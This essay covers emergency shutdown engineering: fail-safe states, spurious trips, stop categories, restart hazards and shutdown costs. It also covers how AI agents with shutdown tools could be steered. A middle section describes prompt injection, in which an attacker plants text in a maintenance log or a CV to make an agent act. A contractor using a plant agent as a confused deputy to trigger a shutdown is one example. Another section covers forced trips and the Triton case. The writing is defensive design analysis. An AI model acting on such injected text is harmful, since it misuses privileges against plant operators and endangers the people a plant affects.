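# Who may trigger an emergency shutdown, and how AI agents' access to emergency actions is abused

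## How emergency shutdowns work and the two ways they fail

An emergency shutdown moves a machine, plant or computer network from normal operation to a state its designers chose in advance as safe. For example, a refinery closes valves, a railway brakes its trains, a factory cuts power to a robot, or a security team disconnects an infected computer. Engineers call this a trip. Most of the theory comes from the oil, gas and chemical industries, where two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, govern the equipment that performs trips.

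An emergency shutdown can fail to happen when there is danger, or happen when there is none, and reducing one error tends to make the other more common. Engineers have good methods for balancing the two when the errors come from random equipment failures, but attackers don't behave like random failures. Organisations now let language models operate software on their own, so an attacker may be able to reach an emergency control just by writing something that a model will read.

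A simple example is a plant with one pressurised reactor. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure near its target by opening and closing a vent. A separate safety instrumented system (SIS), made up of sensors, logic and valves, shuts the plant down if the pressure climbs too high. A human operator watches the screens and has a stop button. An AI agent reads the plant's measurements, maintenance logs and staff messages, and can request changes.

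*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant much like this one, in which a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent protective functions, with language-model agents placed above them. It is hypothetical and its limits are not recommendations for a real plant, but they give example figures for the steps of a trip.

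### One trip, step by step

The simulated reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. Suppose the vent partly clogs and hydrogen builds up. The control system opens the vent further, with little effect, and an alarm sounds. The operator or the agent may still bring the pressure down, for instance by lowering the temperature target. If neither does, the pressure reaches 4.00 bar and the SIS acts.

A pressure transmitter sends its reading to the logic solver, a dedicated controller that compares the reading with the limit. Many plants use several transmitters and a voting rule. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) works through an example in which two of three transmitters must report high pressure. Once the reading passes the limit, the logic solver typically cuts the current that holds the valves in their normal position. In *Control systems*, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and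 Safety Executive (HSE), recommends valves that move to their tripped position when they lose signal, power or air, for example under the force of a spring. Such valves need no energy supply to trip, and a cut cable trips them just as a command does.

In the simulated plant, this first trip stops the heating and fully opens both the vent and a separate blowdown valve. The feed keeps flowing because the reaction absorbs heat and the incoming liquid adds to the cooling. The safe state depends on the process. If the pressure still rises to 4.35 bar, another trip cuts the feed to 40 per cent and stops the plant.

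The trip then latches, meaning the valves stay where they are even after the pressure has fallen. Somebody has to request a reset, and the logic accepts the request only when the pressure is below a lower threshold, 3.80 bar for the first trip. HSE likewise advises against trips that reset themselves, unless the designers can justify it.

The SIS is kept separate from the ordinary control system, although both measure the same pressure, so that one broken sensor doesn't defeat both. In one of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, a sensor reports the pressure to the control system as 1.2 bar lower than it is. The controller closes the vent to bring the reading back to 3.0 bar, which would put the true pressure at 4.2 bar. The SIS has its own measurement and trips at 4.00 bar. If it had shared the faulty sensor, it would not have tripped until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. The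 simulated SIS always receives the true pressure, but real safety sensors can break too.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists this protection against shared failures first among five reasons for separation under IEC 61511. Separation also lets engineers change the control system, which they do often, without touching the SIS. It makes the SIS easier to validate, reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound, and helps keep intruders out. Older plants kept the two systems on physically separate networks and often used different suppliers. By 2017 the two systems increasingly shared a network and sometimes an engineering workstation, and the association warns that cyber risk grows with this integration.

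Even with separation, an AI agent can cause a trip. In the simulated plant, an agent's request passes through the SIS before it reaches a valve, and any active trip overrides it. The agents cannot disable a trip, change the trip limits or bypass the protective logic, but they can still make a bad adjustment that drives the pressure up to the limit.

### Missed trips and needless ones

A demand is a real hazardous condition that requires a trip, such as the high pressure in the reactor. A dangerous failure is one that stops the protection from acting when there is a demand. A spurious trip is a trip without a demand, whether a fault, a mistake or an attack caused it. A spurious trip that an attacker causes on purpose is a forced trip.

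The same valve can fail to close in an emergency or close when nothing is wrong with the plant. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a note by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, gives an example of each. The dangerous failure is a ball valve that has jammed and cannot close. The spurious trip happens when an air line breaks and the valve loses the pressure that holds it open, so it closes and shuts down the plant. The broken air line is obvious at once, but the jammed valve goes unnoticed until somebody tests it or the plant needs it.

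Engineers measure the risk of a missed trip by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the protection does not act when it is needed. Kenexis assigns a single device an illustrative PFD of 0.033, or about one failure in 30 demands. That would place the device in the lowest of the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, which covers PFDs from 0.01 to 0.1, according to *TPK4120*, a set of university lecture notes (Vatn, 2022). The PFD depends heavily on how often the device is tested, because a hidden fault can arise at any time after one test and lasts until the next. The average PFD of a single device is roughly its rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the interval between tests, so testing twice as often roughly halves it.

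The spurious trip rate (STR) measures the opposite error, how often the protection trips without a demand. Kenexis gives the same device an STR of 4.5 per million hours, or about one needless shutdown every 25 years.

If a second identical device is added and either one can trip the plant, a demand is missed only when both are broken at once. The PFD then falls from 0.033 to 0.0014, if the two fail independently. But either device can also trip the plant by mistake, so the STR doubles to about one needless shutdown in 13 years. If a trip instead requires both devices, spurious trips become very rare, but the PFD rises to 0.066, twice that of a single device, because one jammed device is enough to block the trip.

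Giving people stop buttons involves the same trade-off between missed and spurious trips. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on about one demand in ten, and on one in a hundred at best. If the operator's instruments and valves were entirely separate from the SIS's, the operator and the SIS together would miss only about one demand in 300. If both depend on the same valve, a jam defeats both, and HSE notes that valves and other actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. In either case, every mistaken press of the button adds to the spurious trips.

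Those extra trips can be dangerous as well as expensive. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list several problems besides lost production: a sudden stop strains equipment, restarting carries its own risk of an accident, and in some systems the needless action is itself the hazard, as when an airbag inflates in a moving car. IEC 61508 nevertheless classes the failures behind these trips as "safe" failures, and Ye observes that safety engineers often neglect the STR for that reason.

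They calculate an STR by adding up equipment failures, faults that trip the plant by design once the system detects them, and false demands, such as a reflection of the sun that sets off a fire detector. The calculation does not include a person trying to cause a trip, so an STR of once in 25 years does not show how often a plant would stop during an attack.

### What an AI agent can do, and how outsiders can steer it

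An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over several steps, without a person approving each one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes an agent's usual parts: a model, a goal, triggers that start it, outside sources of data, and privileges that determine what it may access.

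The model produces only text. Its developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and a description. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the necessary details, such as "isolate" and the name of a computer, or "shut down" and the name of a reactor. Ordinary software outside the model receives the request, applies any checks the developers have programmed, and carries it out. An agent's power over a plant therefore depends on which tools it has and which checks the software applies.

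*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes such a list for a simulated chemical plant. The model could change a target within fixed limits, switch on a ready-made protective component, run an approved procedure, order an orderly shutdown, or do nothing. A program checked every proposal before it took effect. The most expensive of the four model configurations kept the plant within its limits in all 39 test runs. With the ordinary control system alone, the plant tripped in 15 of them.

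The runs that required no action are more informative about emergency actions. Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of these 60 runs and did no harm in 41 of the 42. In the other run, a model mistook a disturbance that would have corrected itself for a compound fault. It made a series of adjustments, each of which passed the checks, until a vessel drained to its low-level limit and the plant tripped. The trip was not strictly spurious, since the level really was too low by then, but the agent had caused the low level.

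No model in Alhazmi's 156 supervised runs ended by ordering a shutdown. This is weak evidence about whether a model would stop a plant when it should, because the five scenarios that led to a trip under ordinary control were all recoverable and the scoring counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. Vyas and Mercangöz also score their agents on keeping the plant running. Without an agent, 18 of their 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. When a validation step screened the agents' actions, five to eight did for three of the four models. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe the operator's job as reaching a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown, and they want agents to support that job. Neither Alhazmi's experiments nor those of Vyas and Mercangöz included anyone trying to mislead the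 agent.

The usual way to mislead an agent is prompt injection, which means placing text in what the agent reads in order to steer what it does. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may follow it. This can happen because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to resist them and by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be completely fixed. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly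 use every tool the agent can call.

In the example plant, a contractor may have permission to write in the maintenance log but not to stop the reactor. If the agent reads the log and has a shutdown tool, the contractor could write an entry that leads the agent to use the tool on their behalf. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that detection is delayed because the agent acts under its own identity, which makes the records look legitimate.

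### What an attacker may want from a shutdown system

Some attackers want to prevent an emergency shutdown that a plant needs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (March 2022) alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and his co-conspirators broke into a foreign refinery between May and September 2017 and installed malware known as Triton on its safety system. According to the indictments, they designed Triton to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal, but it caused a fault and the system shut the refinery down twice.

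The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the fault to bugs in the malware. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically went to its safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The FBI advises always keeping safety systems on isolated networks. The refinery's trips were spurious rather than forced, since the attackers wanted to keep the SIS from tripping the plant. The case also suggests that stopping a plant through its SIS is easier than disabling the SIS unnoticed, because fail-safe equipment tends to trip when an intruder makes a mistake.

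An attacker can exploit that tendency to force a shutdown by triggering the protection, without having to defeat it. The motive may be to cause lost production, to extort money, or to create disorder by forcing a stop at a bad moment.

An attacker can also force repeated trips to wear down operators' trust. Ye warns that a high spurious trip rate undermines operators' confidence in a protective function, and that they may then bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Ye has faulty equipment in mind, but staff who cannot tell a forced trip from one caused by a faulty sensor have the same reason to bypass the function. While it is bypassed, it will not respond to a real hazard, so the attacker has prevented a trip without breaking into the SIS.

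The designer of an emergency stop therefore has to decide who or what may trigger it, on what evidence, and who may undo it. (An AI system that resists being switched off is a different problem, because the AI is then the thing to be stopped.) In the example plant, the SIS acts only on a pressure reading. The operator can weigh more evidence but misses perhaps one demand in ten. The agent can take in more than either, including logs and messages, but these are the evidence that the most people can write. An agent with the power to restart the reactor could also be persuaded to do so while the danger remains.

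## The fail-safe state and when stopping is dangerous

The fail-safe state is the condition that designers choose for a system to enter when it trips or loses power or signal. For a bench saw, this is "off". But an aircraft has to keep flying, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after its chain reaction has stopped.

Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, distinguishes the safe state of the thing being protected, such as a plant, from the safe state of the devices that protect it. A plant is in its safe state when the risk of harm is gone or low enough. A valve is in its safe state when its position helps to achieve that. "Fail-safe" describes the valve, which moves to its safe position by itself when certain foreseeable faults occur, such as a power failure. A fail-safe valve can therefore still endanger the plant if its designers chose the wrong position. For example,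 a spring that closes the valve when the power fails protects the plant if the valve is on a fuel line, but creates a hazard if it cuts off cooling water.

The safe state may be to stop, start, continue as normal or continue in a reduced mode. In Lundteigen's examples, an oil and gas facility shuts down, an airbag inflates, and a ship either drops anchor or makes for the nearest port on reduced engine power. Even in an "emergency shutdown" of an oil and gas facility, the safety systems close valves and stop the main generators but also start the fire pumps and an emergency generator.

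"Off" means only that a system has no power. A controlled wind-down, such as the orderly shutdown that Alhazmi's models could trigger, uses power to stop a system in steps. In a reduced mode, the system keeps working at a lower output. Any of these can be the right safe state, but sometimes, as with the airbag, no single state is right in every situation. For such cases, Lundteigen advises choosing the state that is safe in the most critical operating mode, even though it will be wrong in some others.

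The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system so that it halts "in a safe state". Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt dangerous systems, that the Act leaves open what counts as a safe state.

### De-energise-to-trip and the stop categories

The spring-loaded valves that HSE recommends are de-energise-to-trip equipment, which needs a continuous supply of energy to hold its normal position and trips when that supply stops. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), an engineering standard from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies this principle to losses of electrical power, air supply and control signal. It does not cover internal failures of the instruments, and a jammed valve will not move to its default position, whichever position was chosen.

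The benefit comes from how components tend to fail. Relays are the electrically operated switches in many trip circuits. According to Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?*, about 80 per cent of relay failures leave the contacts open and another 10 per cent are coil failures, both of which stop the current. In the remaining 10 per cent, the contacts short-circuit and the current keeps flowing. So in a de-energise-to-trip circuit, roughly nine relay failures in ten cause a spurious trip and one in ten blocks a trip that the plant may need.

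Some devices cannot be made to fail in a safe direction. For these, Lundteigen recommends backups such as local batteries, stored pressurised fluid or a second communication link.

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop because the motors can no longer help slow the machine. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control and then lose power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robot arms keep to their programmed path during a category 2 stop.

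An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and it must override every other function. The motor maker JVL reproduces this rule in a manual and adds that the choice between the two depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Cutting the power immediately (category 0) is quicker to do, but a heavy spinning part may take longer to coast to rest than if the motor braked it first (category 1). Category 2 leaves power on in the machine, which can then move again. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out this category in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

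A category 1 stop needs energy, so a machine cannot perform one after a power cut unless it has stored energy. If a safe stop depends on the motor's braking, the designers have to plan separately for a power failure.

### Is stopping always safe?

People often argue that everyone should have a stop button because stopping is always safe. This is true only if the system does no harm while stopping or once stopped, and stays safe afterwards without attention. Nobody can depend on it running, and restarting it must be no more dangerous than leaving it on would have been. If all these conditions hold, a needless stop only loses production, and it makes sense to let anyone order one as long as lost production matters less than a missed emergency.

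An escalator comes close to meeting these conditions. The hazard is easy to see, the stop button is beside it, and pressing the button is generally safe. But Perez notes that an unwarranted stop can injure riders because the escalator stops at once.

Chemical and nuclear reactors can do harm while stopping or soon afterward. Lundteigen explains that some chemical processes have to continue until a particular reaction is complete, because an interruption could lead to a runaway, in which the reaction heats itself faster and faster. In a nuclear reactor, the operators can end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps must keep running. A button that cut power to everything would be dangerous in either plant, but almost anyone could safely press one that started the correct shutdown sequence.

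An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it has landed. Lundteigen gives its safe state as continuing to the nearest airport. The crew can still shut down a burning engine if the others will keep the aircraft in the air, so shutting down one part of a system may be safe even when shutting down the whole system would be fatal.

Stopping a hospital ventilator creates an emergency because it pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. If the ventilator is doing harm, staff need another way to give the patient air before they switch it off. If the power fails, the ventilator should keep running on a battery and sound an alarm.

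Millions of people depend on a power grid, and its generators depend on one another. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large generator trips, the frequency of the whole grid falls, and if it falls far enough, other generators disconnect to protect their turbines. Each disconnection puts one machine in its safe state but takes more supply away from the grid, so a series of stops that are correct for each power station can black out a region. Grid operators guard against this by automatically disconnecting some customers, which keeps the grid running in a reduced mode.

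### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars that froze mid-ride and stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that some stopped inside intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

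Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the failure to a backlog of confirmation requests. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, a precaution Waymo had added when it had few cars on the road. This had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo did not publish how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 successful crossings do not give a failure rate.

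A car that halts in its lane to wait for an answer is much like a machine after a category 2 stop, stationary but powered and ready to move. This may be a reasonable precaution for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason obstruct the roads. Axios warned that they could block emergency crews in an earthquake or a fire. That was a projection, not a report of what happened in this outage, but Waymo did cite the need to keep clear of emergency vehicles as a reason for suspending its service.

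The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had already been pressing for a stricter definition of the safe state for such cars, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition" and which has no agreed minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as still needing a human to fall back on. He also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so particular cars would have had to move first, which is hard to arrange if the software treats every car as independent.

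Waymo ended the episode by directing the cars to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves. For the longer term, it moved the cars' default away from stopping by sending them information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively.

These cases do not rule out a weaker version of the argument, that anyone may send a system to its safe state provided its designers have worked out what that state is and built the necessary steps into the button. This is a good rule for an escalator and for many industrial plants, but it relies on the designers, and everyone who has since modified or operated the system, to have foreseen the situation in which somebody presses the button.

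### Lac-Mégantic: a stopped train that nobody had secured

On the night of 5 July 2013 a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. It carried about 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. The train ran away two hours later and killed 47 people in the town of Lac-Mégantic, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014).

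The train had mechanical hand brakes, which need no air, and two sets of air brakes. The "independent" brakes act only on the locomotives, and air pressure holds them on, so they weaken as air leaks out. The "automatic" brakes act on the whole train and come on when the pressure in a pipe along the train drops fast enough. The engineer put on the independent brakes and seven hand brakes, released the automatic brakes and shut down four of the five locomotives. He left the lead locomotive running, and its compressor kept up the air pressure.

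Shortly before midnight the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters used its emergency fuel cut-off, which stopped the engine and put out the fire, and then opened the electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. A railway employee at the scene and the traffic controller knew about the fire, but nobody started another locomotive.

The investigators calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay where it was. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds and the independent brakes 215,500, which was more than enough. With the compressor off, the air pressure began to fall by about one pound per square inch each minute. After an hour the independent brakes supplied only 97,400 pounds, the total had dropped to 146,000, and the train began to roll. It travelled 7.2 miles, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of the town.

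Two protections that should have responded to the loss of air or power did not. The automatic brakes needed the pressure to fall by about three pounds per square inch a minute, a threshold meant to keep ordinary fluctuations from triggering them, and the air leaked too slowly to reach it. The locomotive also had a device that monitored the engineer's alertness. On most locomotives, this device applies the brakes when it loses power, but here it was wired directly to the battery, so opening the breakers had no effect on it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested eight of the railway's locomotives and found that five did not brake when the breakers were opened. No rule required them to. If either protection had applied the brakes, the train would probably have stayed in place.

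The firefighters were responding to a real fire, and cutting off the fuel was the right way to put it out. But the running engine was also holding the train on the hill, and the emergency procedure did not account for that. The engineer had tested the hand brakes without first releasing the independent brakes, which hid how weak the hand brakes were. Investigators estimated that with the automatic brakes off, the train would have needed between 18 and 26 hand brakes. The accident is a reason to secure a train before relying on it to stay stopped, but it does not justify keeping firefighters away from the fuel switch.

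Chemical plants can also become dangerous while idle. In 2002 a distillation column exploded at the First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi and injured three workers. The column had been out of operation for five weeks and the company thought it was isolated, but steam leaking through closed valves had been heating 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside.

### The danger of starting again

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest*, which describes the Mississippi explosion, is a common source for the claim that starting and stopping a plant is more dangerous than running it. It reports that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations, and that half of such incidents at refineries occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

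Both figures are old. The first comes from a 1995 guidebook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, which took it from a 1992 compilation of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The second comes from a 2010 trade article.

It is also unclear whether "five times more often" compares incidents per hour or total incidents. The digest adds that most incidents happen during startup, although startup takes up only a small part of a plant's life. If the risk per hour were five times as high during startup as in normal operation, most incidents would happen during startup only if the plant spent more than a sixth of its operating time starting up. If the figure instead means five startup incidents for every one in normal operation, the risk per hour must be far more than five times as high.

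Newer data support a more modest version of the claim. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, uses a 2016 analysis of major losses in the onshore oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Operational failures, rather than equipment failures or other causes, were the main cause of 57 per cent of the losses. Of those, 63 per cent happened during startups, shutdowns, equipment changes or similar transitions, so operational failures during transitions mainly caused about 36 per cent of all the losses. Startup was by far the most common of these transitions.

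*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) classifies 81 incidents that companies reported to the Chemical Safety Board between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 41 happened during normal operation, 25 while a plant was shut down for maintenance, and only 15 during startups, shutdowns and temporary operations combined. The sample excludes accidents the Board investigated in full, so some of the worst are missing.

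Phases with a small share of incidents can still have a high risk per hour if they are short. If plants spent five hours in those three phases for every 95 in normal operation, the 15 incidents in those phases would mean an hourly rate about seven times that of normal operation, which had 41. These hours are hypothetical, because Al-Douri and colleagues did not measure how long each phase lasted. Still, their counts make it hard to argue that most incidents happen during startup.

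None of these sources isolates emergency trips, because they combine planned shutdowns with unplanned ones, and routine startups with restarts after an emergency. In two of the digest's three cases the trouble began with a startup, but one startup followed a long outage to install a new control system, and the other followed an attempted startup that ran into mechanical problems. Measuring the danger of a spurious trip would require counting the accidents that follow such trips and dividing by the number of trips. A restart after a spurious trip might be easier than average because the equipment is warm and undamaged, or harder because the vessels hold half-processed material and the crew had no time to prepare.

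Inexperience probably adds to the danger. Clarke points out that plants now run for so long that an operator may go years without a shutdown or restart. He recommends annual tests on the procedures and practice on a simulator. He also wants companies not to penalise operators who shut down a unit because the situation has become too ambiguous. The risk of restarting is a reason to prepare for restarts and avoid needless trips, but an operator who faces a possible explosion should still stop the plant.

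### What the default gives an attacker

A de-energise-to-trip system responds to a lost signal in the same way whether the cause is a corroded wire or a saboteur. In the example plant, somebody who cuts the cable to a shutdown valve, or closes off its air supply, can stop the reactor without breaking into the SIS, knowing the pressure limit or having permission to order a stop. If the plant requires two of its three pressure transmitters to call for a trip, interfering with one may not stop the reactor, but cutting the valve's cable still can. The people who can stop a plant therefore include everyone who can reach the wiring, air lines and networks that keep it running, whether or not they are authorised to stop it. Attackers can also imitate a stop signal, as they have done to trains.

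The obvious alternative is energise-to-trip, in which the equipment needs power or a signal to act. A cut cable then causes no shutdown, but it also leaves the protection unable to respond to a real demand, and nobody may notice. In *Energize to Trip (ETT) SIFs*, on Emerson Exchange 365, a forum for users of industrial control equipment, an engineer explains that a burnt-out coil in a valve's control causes a spurious trip under de-energise-to-trip but an undetected dangerous failure under energise-to-trip. The same applies to deliberate damage, so reversing the default would let a person who could have forced a trip disable the protection instead, and then wait for an accident or cause one.

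Engineers can reduce this risk by monitoring the circuit continuously, so that a break raises an alarm. The operators must then decide whether to keep running without protection or shut down. If they shut down, the attacker has still forced a stop, but the operators have had time to look for the cause and stop the plant in an orderly way.

That time matters most where the trip itself is hazardous. Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that treats oil with hydrogen at high pressure, where avoiding a spurious release of pressure can outweigh the usual fail-safe rule. In other cases the safe action itself needs energy. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* mentions injecting a chemical to slow a reaction. Foord and Howard conclude that energise-to-trip can work but that there are more ways to get it wrong.

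The reply to the security objection therefore works well for a plant that is safe once it has tripped. A forced trip is visible at once and leaves the plant in a condition its designers prepared for, whereas disabled protection may stay hidden until people are in danger. The reply is much weaker for a ventilator, an aircraft or a grid, where losing the signal can be harmful whether the system then stops or keeps running. Designers of these systems have to make the signal hard to cut, with backup power and a second communications route, and provide a reduced mode that keeps the essential function going.

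## What an unnecessary shutdown costs

If a plant is safe once it has shut down, most of the harm from an unnecessary shutdown is financial. Engineers can then compare that cost with the harm from the accident that a necessary shutdown prevents, and work out how sure they need to be before stopping the plant.

According to Ye, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, the part of an SIS that guards against one hazard. The standard provides no formula for calculating the rate. In practice, the owner decides how many unnecessary shutdowns it will accept, and engineers choose equipment to meet that limit, as the engineering contractor Burns & McDonnell describes in *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018).

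### How often protection trips for no reason

For refineries and chemical plants, the available figures are mostly design assumptions. *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements In Plant* (Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh, 2021) assumes that a faulty level transmitter shuts down a small oil facility once in ten years. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software vendor's manual, uses one false trip per pressure sensor every 100 years. Kenexis's figure is one in 25 years. These rates are for single devices, and a plant has many. If a plant had 100 such devices and each could stop it alone, it would have one to ten spurious trips a year.

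The nuclear industry usually counts unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours in which the chain reaction is running. That is about 80 per cent of a year, so the measure is roughly the number of scrams per reactor per year. NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap*, a post on a forum for nuclear workers and therefore a weak source, counts 22 scrams at US reactors that autumn. The United States has about 94 reactors, so the rate was roughly 0.85 scrams per 7,000 hours if the season lasted three months, or about 0.4 if it lasted six. Either figure is an upper limit on the rate of spurious trips, because some scrams respond to real faults.

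Power grids have the best data. Their protective relays disconnect a line or transformer when they detect a fault, such as a lightning strike. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), the annual review by North America's grid reliability regulator, counts 19,370 operations of this protection in 2024, of which 1,085 (5.6 per cent) were "misoperations". The rate was 6.4 per cent in 2020. Regional rates in 2024 ranged from 4.3 per cent in Texas to 12.3 per cent in the Northeast.

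Regional figures for 2025 are similar. In the central region, which stretches from northern Texas into Canada, the rate was 6.3 per cent, according to an assessment reproduced in the North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026). WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) gives 4.3 per cent for the western grid in the last quarter of the year, up from 3.4 per cent the quarter before, which was the lowest rate WECC had seen there.

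ReliabilityFirst, which oversees one of the six regions, explains in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) that the term "misoperation" covers protection that fails to act or acts too slowly, as well as needless trips. Needless trips are by far the largest category, according to *NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Of the 53 western misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, six were failed or slow trips during a fault. WECC considers these more severe than needless trips because the fault stays on the grid longer and more distant equipment has to clear it.

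Many misoperations begin with a mistake someone made long before the trip. NERC attributes 43 per cent of the 2024 cases to human error, most often incorrect relay settings. In the West the share was 57 per cent, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). Each extra trigger therefore adds settings that someone can get wrong and a device that can break.

### What one needless trip costs

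Lost production is the easiest cost to estimate. In the oil facility that Ansari and colleagues describe, a false trip shuts the plant down in 15 minutes, deciding to restart takes 30 minutes, and restarting takes two and a half hours. If the trip also releases the pressure from the vessels, the total rises from about three hours to five. The facility produces 5,000 barrels a day, so at $60 a barrel the shorter stop delays $37,500 worth of oil and the longer one $62,500.

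The oil can still be sold later, so Ansari and colleagues count only 25 to 75 per cent of its value as lost. On that basis, the three-hour trip costs between about $9,000 and $28,000. Even if a false trip happens only once in ten years, they find it worth spending $8,000 on extra transmitters to prevent it.

Larger plants lose more. Cenosco, which sells a tool that helps customers decide whether to buy more sensors, illustrates the cost with a four-hour shutdown at $100,000 an hour, or $400,000 in total. Burns & McDonnell, which sells the design of shutdown systems, says an unnecessary shutdown of a refinery or chemical plant easily costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

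A nuclear outage can cost millions of dollars. NukeWorker counts 38 forced outages, including scrams, for autumn 2025. They kept reactors offline for 171 days in total, an average of four and a half days each. A typical US reactor produces about 23,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, an average outage would mean about $4 million in lost electricity. An outage that follows a false alarm may well be shorter than one that follows a breakdown.

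These estimates exclude damage from the sudden stop itself, such as the strain on equipment that Lundteigen and Rausand describe. On a grid, a needless trip can also worsen an existing disturbance by taking a healthy line out of service when it is most needed. Misoperations of all kinds occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC analysed for 2024.

The estimates also leave out the danger of restarting. Cenosco notes that such calculations rarely include safety, on the grounds that a spurious trip puts the process in a safe state. But the plant then has to restart, which is hazardous. Nobody seems to have measured how often restarts cause accidents, but if one in 1,000 led to an accident costing $50 million, that would add $50,000 to the average cost of a trip. At one in 100, it would add $500,000, which is more than the lost production in any of the oil and chemical examples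 with a specific figure.

Hurrying to restart makes the danger worse. ReliabilityFirst says grid operators tend to re-energise equipment quickly after a trip, without a thorough diagnosis, because they want to restore power. If the cause is still there, the protection may trip again. A plant manager losing $100,000 an hour is under similar pressure.

### How likely an emergency has to be

Suppose an operator sees a sign of danger and must decide at once whether to trip the plant. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. An unneeded trip costs C. A needed trip prevents harm H, net of the cost of the trip itself.

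If the operator trips the plant, there is a probability of 1 − p that the trip was unnecessary, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is p × H. Tripping is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (H + C).

If C is $0.5 million, in line with the contractor's and vendor's figures for a large plant, and H is $50 million for a serious accident, the threshold is 0.5 / 50.5, or about 1 per cent. Both amounts are illustrative. On these figures, the operator should stop the plant even if there is a 98 per cent chance that the danger isn't real.

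The probability of an accident at which a shutdown becomes justified depends only on the ratio of the accident's cost (H) to the cost of a needless trip (C). If the accident would cost ten times as much as a needless trip, the threshold is about 9 per cent. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1 per cent. At a nuclear plant where a false trip might cost $4 million, a stop to avert a $50 million loss would be justified if the loss were at least about 7 per cent likely, though a serious reactor accident would cost far more than that.

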